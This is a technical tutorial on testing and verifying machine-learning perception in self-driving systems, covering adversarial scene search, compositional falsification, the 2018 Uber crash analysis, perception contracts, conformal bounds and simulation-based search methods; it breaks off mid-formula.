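Suppose a single lighting parameter $\theta$ sets both pixels in the two-pixel car detector with the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2$, so that $R(\theta) = (\theta,\ \theta + 0.2)$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the picture is $(0.5, 0.7)$, as before, and the pixel gradient is about $(-0.85, +0.43)$. Both pixels rise one for one with $\theta$, so the gradient for the lighting is the sum of the two entries, about −0.4, and darkening the scene increases the loss. The score is now $\theta - 0.2$, so the lighting must fall by more than 0.3 before the detector misses the car. The pixel attack needed a change of just over 0.1 per pixel, because it could darken one pixel while brightening the other.

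Jain and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of twelve kinds of object and attacked an image classifier called VGG-16, mainly by rotating the objects. The strongest of their three attacks cut its accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%. VGG-16 misclassified every bus but only 12% of the airplanes. The 30 people surveyed still named the objects correctly 98% of the time.

They compared this with Halton sampling, which spreads trial scenes evenly over the permitted range without using gradients. With rotations of up to 43 degrees either way, the counterexamples from Halton sampling reduced accuracy further than the gradient method's did, to 27.4%, but finding an effective one took five times as many trials. With rotations of up to 17 degrees, accuracy fell only to 75.7%.

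The attack looks for a small change to the scene, so it needs a measure of size. Turning a car by one radian and moving it by one metre both count as changes of 1, and Jain and colleagues doubt that a single function can capture distance for such different parameters. Their results are also component-level. An attack aimed at a collision would need gradients through the controller and the physics of the car as well, and they left the control loop to future work.

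### Simulators learned from data

A generative model learns from examples to produce pictures, so nobody has to build the scene by hand. The search can vary the model's latent variables, which are the numbers it computes a picture from, or its prompt, which is a description in words. Jain and colleagues mention an early case from 2018, in which Song and colleagues searched a model's latent variables to generate new pictures that a classifier gets wrong, instead of altering existing ones.

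World models predict how a situation will change if the system acts in a certain way, and some generate the prediction as video. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists generating test situations and evaluating a system's behaviour among their uses. Because the predictions depend on the system's actions, a closed-loop test is possible in principle. For example, when a car brakes, the next frames show the obstacle approaching more slowly.

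A realistic picture may hide errors of cause and physics. A physics simulator can come with explicit conditions under which its equations hold, whereas the accuracy of a learned simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalises. For example, if a pedestrian walks behind a van, a learned simulator might omit her from every later frame. The street would still look normal, and the car would pass a test it should have failed.

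Such errors can accumulate over a long prediction, and optimisation can exploit them. Wang and colleagues warn that a planner may favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Falsification searches for failures instead, so it would tend to favour scenes in which the model wrongly predicts a crash. A tester would have to check each counterexample for impossible motion before blaming the car.

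Video also lacks the measurements that a specification needs. The two-metre rule requires a distance at every step, but a model that generates only frames does not supply one. Another perception model would have to estimate it and would introduce its own errors. World models that predict objects or occupied space represent geometry more explicitly, although Wang and colleagues caution that these models may miss rare or hidden objects. Wang and colleagues also say that the value of any such test depends on whether the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. If both learned from the same recordings, they may have the same blind spots.

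### What attackers are free to do

Many papers on defending classifiers assume that an attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this assumption in well over fifty papers and asked which real attackers it describes. They distinguished five degrees of freedom and looked for a plausible case of each:

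| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can tell from the original | They found no compelling example |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirate crops or re-films a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A banned visitor wears a disguise to get past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Anything that carries a given content or payload | Spam and malware |
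| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone |

A small norm ball is a poor match even for the requirement it fits best, that nobody notice the change. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but where a black post stands in front of a white wall, the shift turns some pixels from black to white, which is the largest possible change under the max norm.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it could compute a subtle pattern to put on it, but covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car needs a safe response to a missing sign even when there is no attacker.

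Gilmer and colleagues direct this argument at work that claims to improve security, and they accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations. Their evidence is a set of scenarios, which they call sketches, so it cannot prove that no attacker ever needs an invisible change. Even an attacker with access to a car's camera feed could replace the whole picture, and would need to keep the change small only if a person or other software were watching the feed.

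The argument is not automatically a reason to choose semantic parameters either. If every stop sign in a simulator stands upright, the search will never try a knocked-over sign. A tester worried about attackers should list the attackers' easiest options, then check that the search space contains them.

### When the correct answer changes

A norm-ball attack assumes that small changes leave the true label alone. The opposite error occurs when a change alters the true label but the model keeps its old answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call inputs of this kind invariance-based adversarial examples. If $f$ is the classifier, $O(x)$ the label that a careful human would give, and $x^*$ the changed input, the two errors are:

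$$\text{norm-ball attack: } f(x^*) \neq f(x),\ O(x^*) = O(x)$$

$$\text{invariance-based: } f(x^*) = f(x),\ O(x^*) \neq O(x)$$

Jacobsen and colleagues found such inputs by building a network that can run backwards. It converts a picture into a long list of numbers, only some of which affect the label. They combined the numbers that affect the label from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 labels.

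Training a model to resist norm-ball attacks can make this problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test digits, to keep its correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes within that limit can turn some digits into others, so the guarantee can hold while the model's answer is no longer correct. On digits changed within the limit, the model agreed with human labellers 60% of the time when a program had made the changes, and only 12% of the time when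 a person had made them.

Changes are more likely to alter the correct label when the norm ball is larger. A change of one brightness level in 256 is very unlikely to turn a photographed car into anything else. But with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the program changed the human label for 21% of the digits it tried, and with changes of up to 0.4, it did so for 37%. Changes made by hand within the 0.4 limit succeeded for 88%. Tramèr and colleagues used simple digits because no other vision task had models that were robust in large norm balls.

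A better measure of distance will not remove the problem. To do so, it would always have to place pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because one could then label any new picture correctly from its nearest labelled example. The tester therefore has to establish the correct answer again after every change.

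A simulator records every car in a scene, so it can supply the new label automatically. But the record will still list a car as present even if the scene becomes too dark for a human to see it. It would be unfair to blame the detector for missing that car, although a collision in the dark still violates the two-metre rule, which depends on positions rather than the picture. With a generative model, there may be no such record. A prompt for a car in fog may produce a picture without a car, which makes "no car" the right answer, so a person or an independent model has to label what the picture shows.

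When the search changes a label, the correct behaviour can change too. If the search turns a traffic light from green to red, a car that previously drove on should now stop. Jain and colleagues define a counterexample by comparing the new output with the old one. This works for an object's name as long as the object remains recognisable, which their survey checked. But a detector that reports a car's position should change its output when the car moves.

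### Malware that must still work

In malware detection, too, a change can alter the correct answer. If an attacker edits a malicious program until it no longer runs, a detector that classifies it as harmless is correct. A successful attack must get the program past the detector and keep it working.

Many detectors don't process the program itself. They first convert it into a list of features, for example which permissions it requests and which web addresses it contains. In a driving simulator, the renderer turns any list of parameters into a picture, but there is generally no such map from a list of features back to a program. The conversion is not differentiable either, so an attacker cannot pass a gradient back to the program as Jain and colleagues did with scenes. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set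 out four constraints that a realistic attack has to define:

- Available transformations: which edits the attacker can make, for instance adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the program must still do after the edits.
- Plausibility: whether the program would look genuine to an analyst who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the edits survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

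The list also applies to a patch on a stop sign. The attacker can print the patch and stick it on the sign, a human driver must still recognize the sign as a stop sign, a passer-by should not find it odd, and the pattern must survive the camera's image compression.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count a program's semantics as preserved if the edited version passes the same tests as the original. The edited program may still have lost a function that none of the tests covers.

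Real edits also have side effects. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature and raises an alarm when the total is above zero, and a program scores 0.5. Adding a feature with a weight of −0.7 should lower the score to −0.2 and let the program pass. But the code that carries this feature needs other components, whose features add 0.3, so the real score is 0.1 and the detector still raises the alarm. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions side-effect features, and they can help or hurt the attacker. In general, nobody can calculate their exact effect in advance.

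For this reason, *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) favours generating the changes directly on programs. Searching feature lists is still a useful first step, because Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working attack on the program can exist only if one of the permitted feature lists evades detection. The reverse does not hold, so an evasive feature list is only a candidate until someone has built the program and tested that it runs.

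## Finding the conditions in which a component error matters

Even with few semantic parameters, a search can use most of its trials on harmless errors, such as misread images at distances where the brake relies on radar. Compositional falsification, which Dreossi and colleagues introduced in 2017, first works out where a component error could change the outcome, then looks for errors there.

### Subtracting one safe set from another

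The method separates the machine-learning component from the rest of the system and tests the rest with two imaginary components. It has four steps:

1. Replace the component with a perfect one and find the environments in which the system satisfies its specification. Call this set $U^+$.
2. Replace it with a component that is always wrong and find the safe environments again. Call this set $U^-$.
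3. Subtract the second set from the first, $U_{rou} = U^+ \setminus U^-$. What remains is the region of uncertainty, where the system is safe if the component is right and unsafe if it is always wrong. Search this region for inputs that the real component gets wrong.
4. Put the real component back and run the full system on each of these inputs. If no run violates the specification, update the region and return to the search.

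The first two steps don't need pictures. A perfect detector's answer follows from the obstacle's true position, and an always-wrong detector gives the opposite answer, so a few numbers, such as speed and distance, are enough to describe the environment. With whole-number speeds from 0 to 40 mph and distances from 0 to 60 metres, there are only 2,501 combinations to simulate with each detector. Dreossi and colleagues estimated the safe sets from sampled runs using Breach, a falsification tool, so the borders of the region are approximate.

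The method also reports the environments outside $U^+$. The system fails there even with a perfect detector, so a better detector would not help.

How much the subtraction narrows the search depends on the rest of the system. If a brake relied on its camera alone and the camera always missed the obstacle, the car would never brake. Almost no environment with an obstacle ahead would be in $U^-$, so the region of uncertainty would be nearly as large as $U^+$. The search becomes much narrower only if something else, such as radar, keeps the car safe when the camera fails.

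### The emergency brake, worked through

In the main experiment, a simulated car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. The specification required the distance between them to stay above zero, meaning no collision. The radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, a neural network classified the camera's pictures, and if the network detected a vehicle, the brake went into a warning mode. The search for harmful misclassifications could therefore ignore starting distances below 30 metres.

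One candidate in the region of uncertainty was a car travelling at 25 mph, 40 metres from the obstacle. The researchers now needed a picture of a vehicle at that distance that the network would misread. They described each picture by the vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On their distance scale, 0.2 stood for 40 metres. They had already found that one of their networks, AlexNet, tended to miss vehicles near the middle of the road in dark pictures. They generated the picture (0.5, 0.2, 0.2), ran the full system with it, and obtained a robustness value of −24.60. They tested other candidates in the same way:

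| Speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Picture | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | misread | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | misread | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | misread | −24.38 |
| 28 | 50 | misread | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | misread | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | misread | 7.67 |
| 27 | 45 | vehicle moved to the right, recognised | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | vehicle moved to the left, recognised | 12.41 |

With this specification, the robustness value is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run. The car that started at 28 mph and 50 metres therefore came no closer than 9.93 metres, and the misread picture did no harm. A value of −24.60 means the simulated car went 24.6 metres past the obstacle. The simulation evidently doesn't stop cars at the point of impact, so a lower value doesn't mean a more violent crash.

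The last two rows are a control. They use the same speeds and distances as two of the collisions, and only the vehicle's sideways position differs. In both rows, the network recognised the vehicle and the brake prevented a collision, so the network's misreading of the picture caused those two collisions.

It would have been hard to guess which errors were harmful. The error at 24 mph and 35 metres was harmless, but the one at 25 mph and 40 metres led to a collision, even though the car had more room. A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) that starts braking when the radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres can stop in time with a gentle deceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared. The network's error therefore can't fully explain the collision. The way this brake switches between its modes must have contributed, and an engineer might be able to remove the failure by changing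 the controller instead of the network.

The experiment used two networks trained to label general photographs, AlexNet from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015. It demonstrates the procedure, but its error patterns don't show how the detectors in current cars fail.

### A thousand pictures and an approximate classifier

To find out which pictures the networks misread, Dreossi and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from the cube formed by the three picture parameters. Random points tend to leave clumps and gaps, so they used sampling methods with low discrepancy. The discrepancy of a set $X$ of $m$ points is the largest difference, over all boxes $B$ in the cube, between the share of points in the box and the box's volume:

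$$D(X) = \sup_B \left| \frac{\#(X,B)}{m} - \mathrm{vol}(B) \right|$$

A box that fills 15% of the cube should therefore contain close to 150 of the 1,000 points.

They used lattice sampling for the two networks. The $i$-th point is $(i/m, \{i\alpha_1\}, \{i\alpha_2\})$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are irrational and the curly brackets denote the fractional part. With $\sqrt{2}$, $\sqrt{3}$ and $m = 1000$, the first two points are (0.001, 0.414, 0.732) and (0.002, 0.828, 0.464). Halton sampling, the other method in the paper, writes the counting numbers in a prime base and puts their digits in reverse order after the point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 10, 11 and 100 become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.125 in decimal. Each parameter uses a different prime. A tester can stop or extend a Halton sequence at any time, but this form of lattice requires choosing $m$ in advance.

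Linear interpolation between the 1,000 outputs then gives an approximate classifier, which predicts the network's output for any combination of parameters without a new picture. On 300 random test pictures, the approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 26 (an error rate of 0.0867) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (0.1733). These rates measure how closely the approximation copies each network, including its mistakes. Inception-v3 recognised more of the vehicles than AlexNet, although it was harder to copy.

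The approximation is useful for finding clusters of errors. AlexNet did better with vehicles in either lane than in the middle of the road, and the researchers suspected that its training data lacked such pictures. Small pockets of error are easier to miss. A thousand points in a cube is about ten per axis, and a tenth of the distance axis is 20 metres. The lattice did hit one isolated error, the vehicle at 4.88 metres that made no difference to the brake. If no sampled point had landed there, the interpolation would not have shown the error.

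An approximation with a low average error can also be inaccurate where accuracy matters. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) describes surrogate models, which imitate a detector but need less computation. The detector uses data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Surrogates that appeared to fit the training data similarly well led to clearly different performance by the planner that used their output.

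The 2017 demonstration fell short of the method as described. Its 1,000 points covered the whole cube, but distances between 30 and 60 metres make up only 15% of the cube on the paper's scale, so most of the pictures lay outside the region of uncertainty. The researchers also linked distances to pictures by hand and chose the misread picture by inspecting a plot. In a second experiment, in which a simulated car had to brake for cows, they skipped the two imaginary components and tried the network's errors directly in the simulator. Most of those errors caused a collision. Neither experiment measured how many trials the region of uncertainty saves.

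### Errors that come and go

Seshia and colleagues write that the region of uncertainty comprises "all environment behaviors that could lead to a system-level failure" when the component malfunctions. This is true only if no component can do worse than one that is always wrong. The method never searches environments that are safe with both imaginary components, so it could miss failures caused by a component that is right at one moment and wrong at the next, which neither imaginary component represents.

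Let $w$ be a list of the steps at which the component errs, and $U_w$ the environments that are safe under that pattern of errors. Some pattern of errors causes a failure in every environment of the set

$$U^+ \setminus \bigcap_w U_w$$

The region of uncertainty accounts for only the pattern in which every step is wrong. It always lies within this larger set but may not cover all of it.

A car's software might predict where an object is going by comparing its current position with earlier ones, and start afresh whenever the object's label changes. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the car's lane. If she is always labelled "pedestrian", or always mislabelled "bicycle", the software measures her sideways movement and the car brakes in time. But if the label changes at every step, the software never has two positions to compare, so it treats her as standing still beside the lane until she is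 in front of the car. Compositional falsification would skip this scene because it is safe with both imaginary components.

A test vehicle operated by Uber used software with this property when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. (The junction accident recreated with Scenic was a separate one, in 2017.) The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but each time it changed her label, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path:

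| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's path |
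| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

By the time shown in the last row, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the system's design allowed. The design also held back emergency braking for one second, and the human operator was looking down at the time.

The crash doesn't prove that changing labels were worse than a constant wrong one. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that the pedestrian would continue along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. That prediction was also wrong, so a constant label of "vehicle" or "bicycle" might also have ended in a collision. In that case, the scene would belong to the region of uncertainty after all. The NTSB gives three reasons for the failed prediction: the system never classified her as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing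 outside a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In Uber's own simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. But this version also recognised the victim as a pedestrian and allowed for crossings outside crosswalks, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history. The crash is still good evidence that real software can lose safety-relevant information when a label changes. An analysis that treats the component as constantly wrong cannot detect this kind of failure.

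This case also shows that "always wrong" can be ambiguous. A detector with two possible answers can be wrong in only one way, but here "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" were all wrong, and the system responded differently to each. A tester would therefore have to run the pessimistic analysis several times.

A tester can partly close the gap by adding intermittent errors to that analysis. If a two-label detector runs ten times a second, a five-second approach has 50 outputs and about $10^{15}$ possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Allowing only one unbroken series of errors reduces this to 1,275 patterns, few enough to test them all. These don't include a rapidly changing label, so the tester would have to add some alternating patterns separately.

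An omitted environment means a missed failure in falsification, but it has worse consequences for a proof of safety. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their framework could also prove a system safe, given a tool that verifies the system with the two imaginary components and a strategy that covers the region of uncertainty. Such a proof would be invalid unless it also covered components that are wrong only some of the time.

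### Contracts that allow any sequence of errors

Perception contracts deal with intermittent errors by allowing the component a whole range of outputs at every step. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) replaces the camera and its networks with a function $M$. Given the true state $x$ of the system and the environment $e$, the function returns a set of values that perception may report. Such a contract has to meet two conditions:

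- Conformance: the real component's output lies in $M(x,e)$, at least in the environments that the contract covers.
- Preservation: if the system is in a chosen set of safe states, it remains in that set whichever value from $M(x,e)$ the controller receives.

The second condition applies to each step separately, so a run that starts in the safe set never leaves it, whether the errors are constant, occasional or alternating.

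A car that keeps to its lane makes a simple example. Let $d$ be its distance in metres from the centre of the lane, positive to the right and negative to the left. Once a second, the controller moves the car back by half of the distance it perceives, $\hat{d}$:

$$d_{next} = d - 0.5\,\hat{d}$$

If $\hat{d}$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the next distance from the centre is at most $0.5|d| + 0.5\varepsilon$. The car is sure to stay within 0.8 metres of the centre if $0.5|d| + 0.5\varepsilon \le 0.8$, so perception may be wrong by up to $1.6 - |d|$ metres. That is 1.6 metres when the car is in the centre and 0.8 metres when it is at the edge of the safe set. No sequence of errors within this bound can take the car out of the safe set, so a directed search only has to look for larger errors.

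A contract $M$ that returns exactly what the real component would output is as hard to analyse as the component, while one that allows every possible value makes it impossible to prove the system safe. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* builds a contract between these extremes. It starts from a proof that the system would be safe if the controller received the true values, then uses that proof to work out which other values are acceptable.

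Conformance is harder to establish than preservation because nobody can check every picture a camera might take. Researchers therefore construct contracts from data, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that such contracts have supported rigorous safety proofs for lane-keeping and automated landing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studied two flight control systems, with 6 and 12 state variables, and adjusted the contracts using data and the safety requirement. The method has to identify the environmental conditions in which it can assure safety. The paper acknowledges a shift in the data as one limitation. For instance, a contract built from pictures taken in clear weather offers no assurance about fog.

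*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues, who replaced a vision system with a simpler surrogate. They measured how closely the surrogate matched real perception but gave no formal bound on how often the real errors would stay within those the surrogate allows. Without such a bound, a valid proof about the surrogate does not establish the same result for the car.

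A car on the road has access to its perceived state but not its true state, so it also has to use the contract in the opposite direction. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a function that maps each perceived value to a bound on its error, which the controller can allow for. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* likewise works back from an observation to the states the contract permits, and combines this with a risk heuristic to correct the perception system's output.

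### Bounds with a stated probability

Conformal prediction can bound a component's errors with a stated probability. The tester compares the component's outputs with the truth in a set of calibration cases and sorts the errors by size. With 99 calibration errors, the next error has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest, provided the next case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Reachability analysis then computes every state the system could reach if the component's errors stay within that bound.

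A single error bound for all situations can be far too cautious. If a detector misjudges distances by up to six metres for faraway cars and one metre for nearby ones, a bound of about six metres would also apply just before the car stops, and the analysis would report collisions that cannot happen. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and Turnquist, 2025) lets the bound depend on the system's state. This gave less conservative results than existing methods in two case studies.

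The simplest way to extend a bound from one step to a whole run is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. For a 95% guarantee over 50 steps, each step may exceed its bound with a probability of at most 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration cases. If different states have separate bounds, each state needs enough calibration cases of its own. The guarantee doesn't hold against an attacker, who can choose inputs unlike the calibration cases.

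Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, handles changing conditions by dividing a task into scenarios, each with its own environment condition. For each scenario, a compact model of perception summarises the network's performance on data recorded in that condition. A proof rule then bounds the probability of a system error however the conditions vary. The case studies are an experimental system that guides airplanes on taxiways and a simulated small racing car with lidar. The recordings must represent each condition well. According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, methods of this kind also often lack guarantees that account for limited data.

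The result can also depend heavily on how errors follow one another. If a detector misses a car in 20% of foggy pictures and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car five times in a row is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. But successive pictures of the same car look alike, so a detector that misses the car in one is likely to miss it in the next. If each miss lasted for all five pictures, the probability would be 20%. A model of perception that includes only the error rate cannot distinguish these cases.

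### Weighing errors by the change in the plan

A contract requires a set of safe states and a proof that the controller stays within it. A cheaper way to rank component errors requires only recorded scenes and a planner. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), Philion and colleagues measure how far an error changes the plan. Their metric, Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), is

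$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{0 < \Delta < T} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\ \|\ p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\big)$$

Here $o^*$ is the list of true objects in the scene, and $A(s)$ is the list that the detector $A$ reports from the sensor data $s$. For each list, the planner assigns probabilities $p$ to the car's positions over the next four seconds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum P \ln(P/Q)$, measures how much the two predictions differ.

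Suppose the planner has two options at a single time step, to stop or not to stop. It would stop with a probability of 90% if it knew about the car ahead, but with a probability of only 5% if the detector missed the car. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.38$. If the missed car is in a distant lane and the probability of stopping only changes from 5% to 4%, the divergence is about 0.001. An ordinary detection score could count each of these errors as one missed car.

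*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that testers compute the mean and median score over all scenes. The median can hide the errors that a directed search is meant to find. If 20 of 1,000 scenes score 2.38 and the rest score zero, the mean is about 0.05 and the median is zero.

PKL scores depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises verifying the planner first, then comparing only scores that come from that same planner. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) notes that when a score gets worse, it is hard to tell whether the detector or the planner is responsible, since a better planner might handle the same errors.

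The metric also assumes that the planner outputs a probability distribution, but *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that some planners don't. If a planner always chooses exactly one path, the divergence is zero when the two paths are identical and infinite otherwise. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* used such a planner and smoothed its outputs into a distribution before computing the divergence.

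Even with a suitable planner, PKL measures how much an error changes the plan, not whether the car violates the specification. A falsely detected obstacle may receive a high score even if it only makes the car slow down harmlessly. If the planner would hit a pedestrian whether or not the detector reports her, the score is zero. PKL compares plans without carrying them out, so a tester who uses it to rank errors still has to replay the highest-ranked ones in the closed loop.

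## Searching by simulation

Whichever scenes the tester selects, the way to learn whether the whole system fails in one of them is to run it. Let $\theta$ be the list of semantic parameters that describes a scene, and $\rho(\theta)$ the robustness value of the run that follows. The search looks for

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta)$$

Each evaluation of $\rho$ requires one simulation, which usually provides no gradient to guide the search. Search methods therefore differ mainly in how they use earlier results to choose the next simulation.

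### One failure, many failures or a probability

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any failure, and most-likely-failure analysis looks for the one that is most probable in the real environment. The third task is to estimate how often the system fails. If $p(\theta)$ describes how likely each scene is in traffic, the failure probability is the expected share of scenes with a violation:

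$$P_{fail} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\rho(\theta) < 0\}\big]$$

An engineer who has to repair the system needs a varied collection of failures, which is not on this list, because ten versions of the same crash usually come from the same bug.

A method that is good at one of these tasks can be bad at another. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification mainly because a search often settles on one failure, for example the most severe. One failure is enough to prove that a brake has a defect, but not to find out how many defects it has. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure accomplishes the other tasks too, because it requires finding failures and working out how likely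 each one is. However, an accurate estimate usually takes far more simulations than finding a first failure.

### Random sampling

The simplest method draws every scene at random and ignores earlier results. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used it to test Apollo in a simulator. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The simulations varied when she started, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. The car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from her, measured between their centres. It broke this rule in 2% of 1,294 simulations.

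If a share $p$ of all scenes fails, the probability of finding at least one failure in $n$ random simulations is $1-(1-p)^n$. When 2% of scenes fail, a tester needs 149 simulations for a 95% chance of finding a failure. If only one scene in a million fails, the tester needs about three million.

Fremont and colleagues then recreated seven of the simulated scenes on a test track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. In the two scenes that had failed in simulation, the car broke the rule in five of eight runs, and in one of these it hit the dummy. In the five scenes that had passed, the car followed the rule in 14 of 15 runs. Random sampling was enough to find failures that carried over to a real car, at least in this small test.

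The VERIFAI toolkit calls these samplers passive because they use no feedback from the simulation. Halton sampling is another example. Active samplers use the scores of earlier runs. Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive sampling for collecting diverse failures and active sampling for quickly generating similar ones. Random sampling is also the baseline for more sophisticated methods, some of which do not outperform it.

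### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenes from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest robustness values, and fits the distribution to them before drawing the next batch. Suppose the only parameter is the delay before a pedestrian starts to cross. The search begins with a normal distribution that has a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Ten simulations give these invented results:

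| Delay (s) | 6.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness value (m) | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The best two delays are 11.6 and 12.4 seconds, so the new mean is $(11.6 + 12.4)/2 = 12.0$. None of the ten runs failed, but the next batch will concentrate on the delays that brought the car closest to the pedestrian.

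The method normally refits the standard deviation as well. With only two samples left, the standard deviation would drop from 2 to 0.4 seconds. A failure at 14 seconds would then lie five standard deviations from the mean, and the search would almost certainly miss it. Larger batches help, and so does moving only part of the way towards the new values. With equal weight on the old and new values, the next mean would be 11 seconds.

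A single normal distribution also fails when the failures form two separate clusters. If the best two delays were 7 and 13 seconds, the new mean would be 10, where the car may be safe. The method works best when the dangerous scenes lie close together. All the simulations in a batch can run at once, so the method is convenient when many computers are available.

### Bayesian optimisation

When each simulation is slow, it is worth spending more computation on choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far, usually a Gaussian process. For any untried scene, the model predicts a robustness value $\mu(\theta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$, which is small near scenes already simulated and large far from them. One common rule picks the scene with the lowest value of

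$$\mu(\theta) - \kappa\,\sigma(\theta)$$

where the constant $\kappa$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose the model predicts 3 metres for scene A with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 5 metres for scene B with an uncertainty of 3. With $\kappa = 1$, A scores 2.5 and B scores 2, so the search tries B. Its prediction is worse, but there is more room for it to be wrong. With $\kappa = 0$, the search would choose A and might never leave the area it already knows.

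The model relies on similar scenes having similar robustness values. That is a reasonable assumption for a car's closest distance to an obstacle while the car brakes normally, but it fails where moving the obstacle slightly makes the detector miss it, because the value then jumps. Gaussian processes also need more data when there are more parameters, and fitting them becomes slow after thousands of simulations. Bayesian optimisation therefore suits searches with few parameters and perhaps a few hundred runs.

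### Several specifications at once

A car has to obey many rules, and a search that joins them with "and" works only on whichever rule is closest to failing. Multi-armed bandit algorithms instead divide the simulations among the rules. The name refers to a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each rule is a machine, and playing it means running a simulation to try to lower that rule's robustness value. The reward is how far the value falls relative to where it started, so the units cancel out. Zhang and colleagues' method for formulas that mix engine speed and road speed, described earlier, works this way.

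A widely used algorithm, UCB1, chooses the rule $i$ with the largest

$$\bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n_i}}$$

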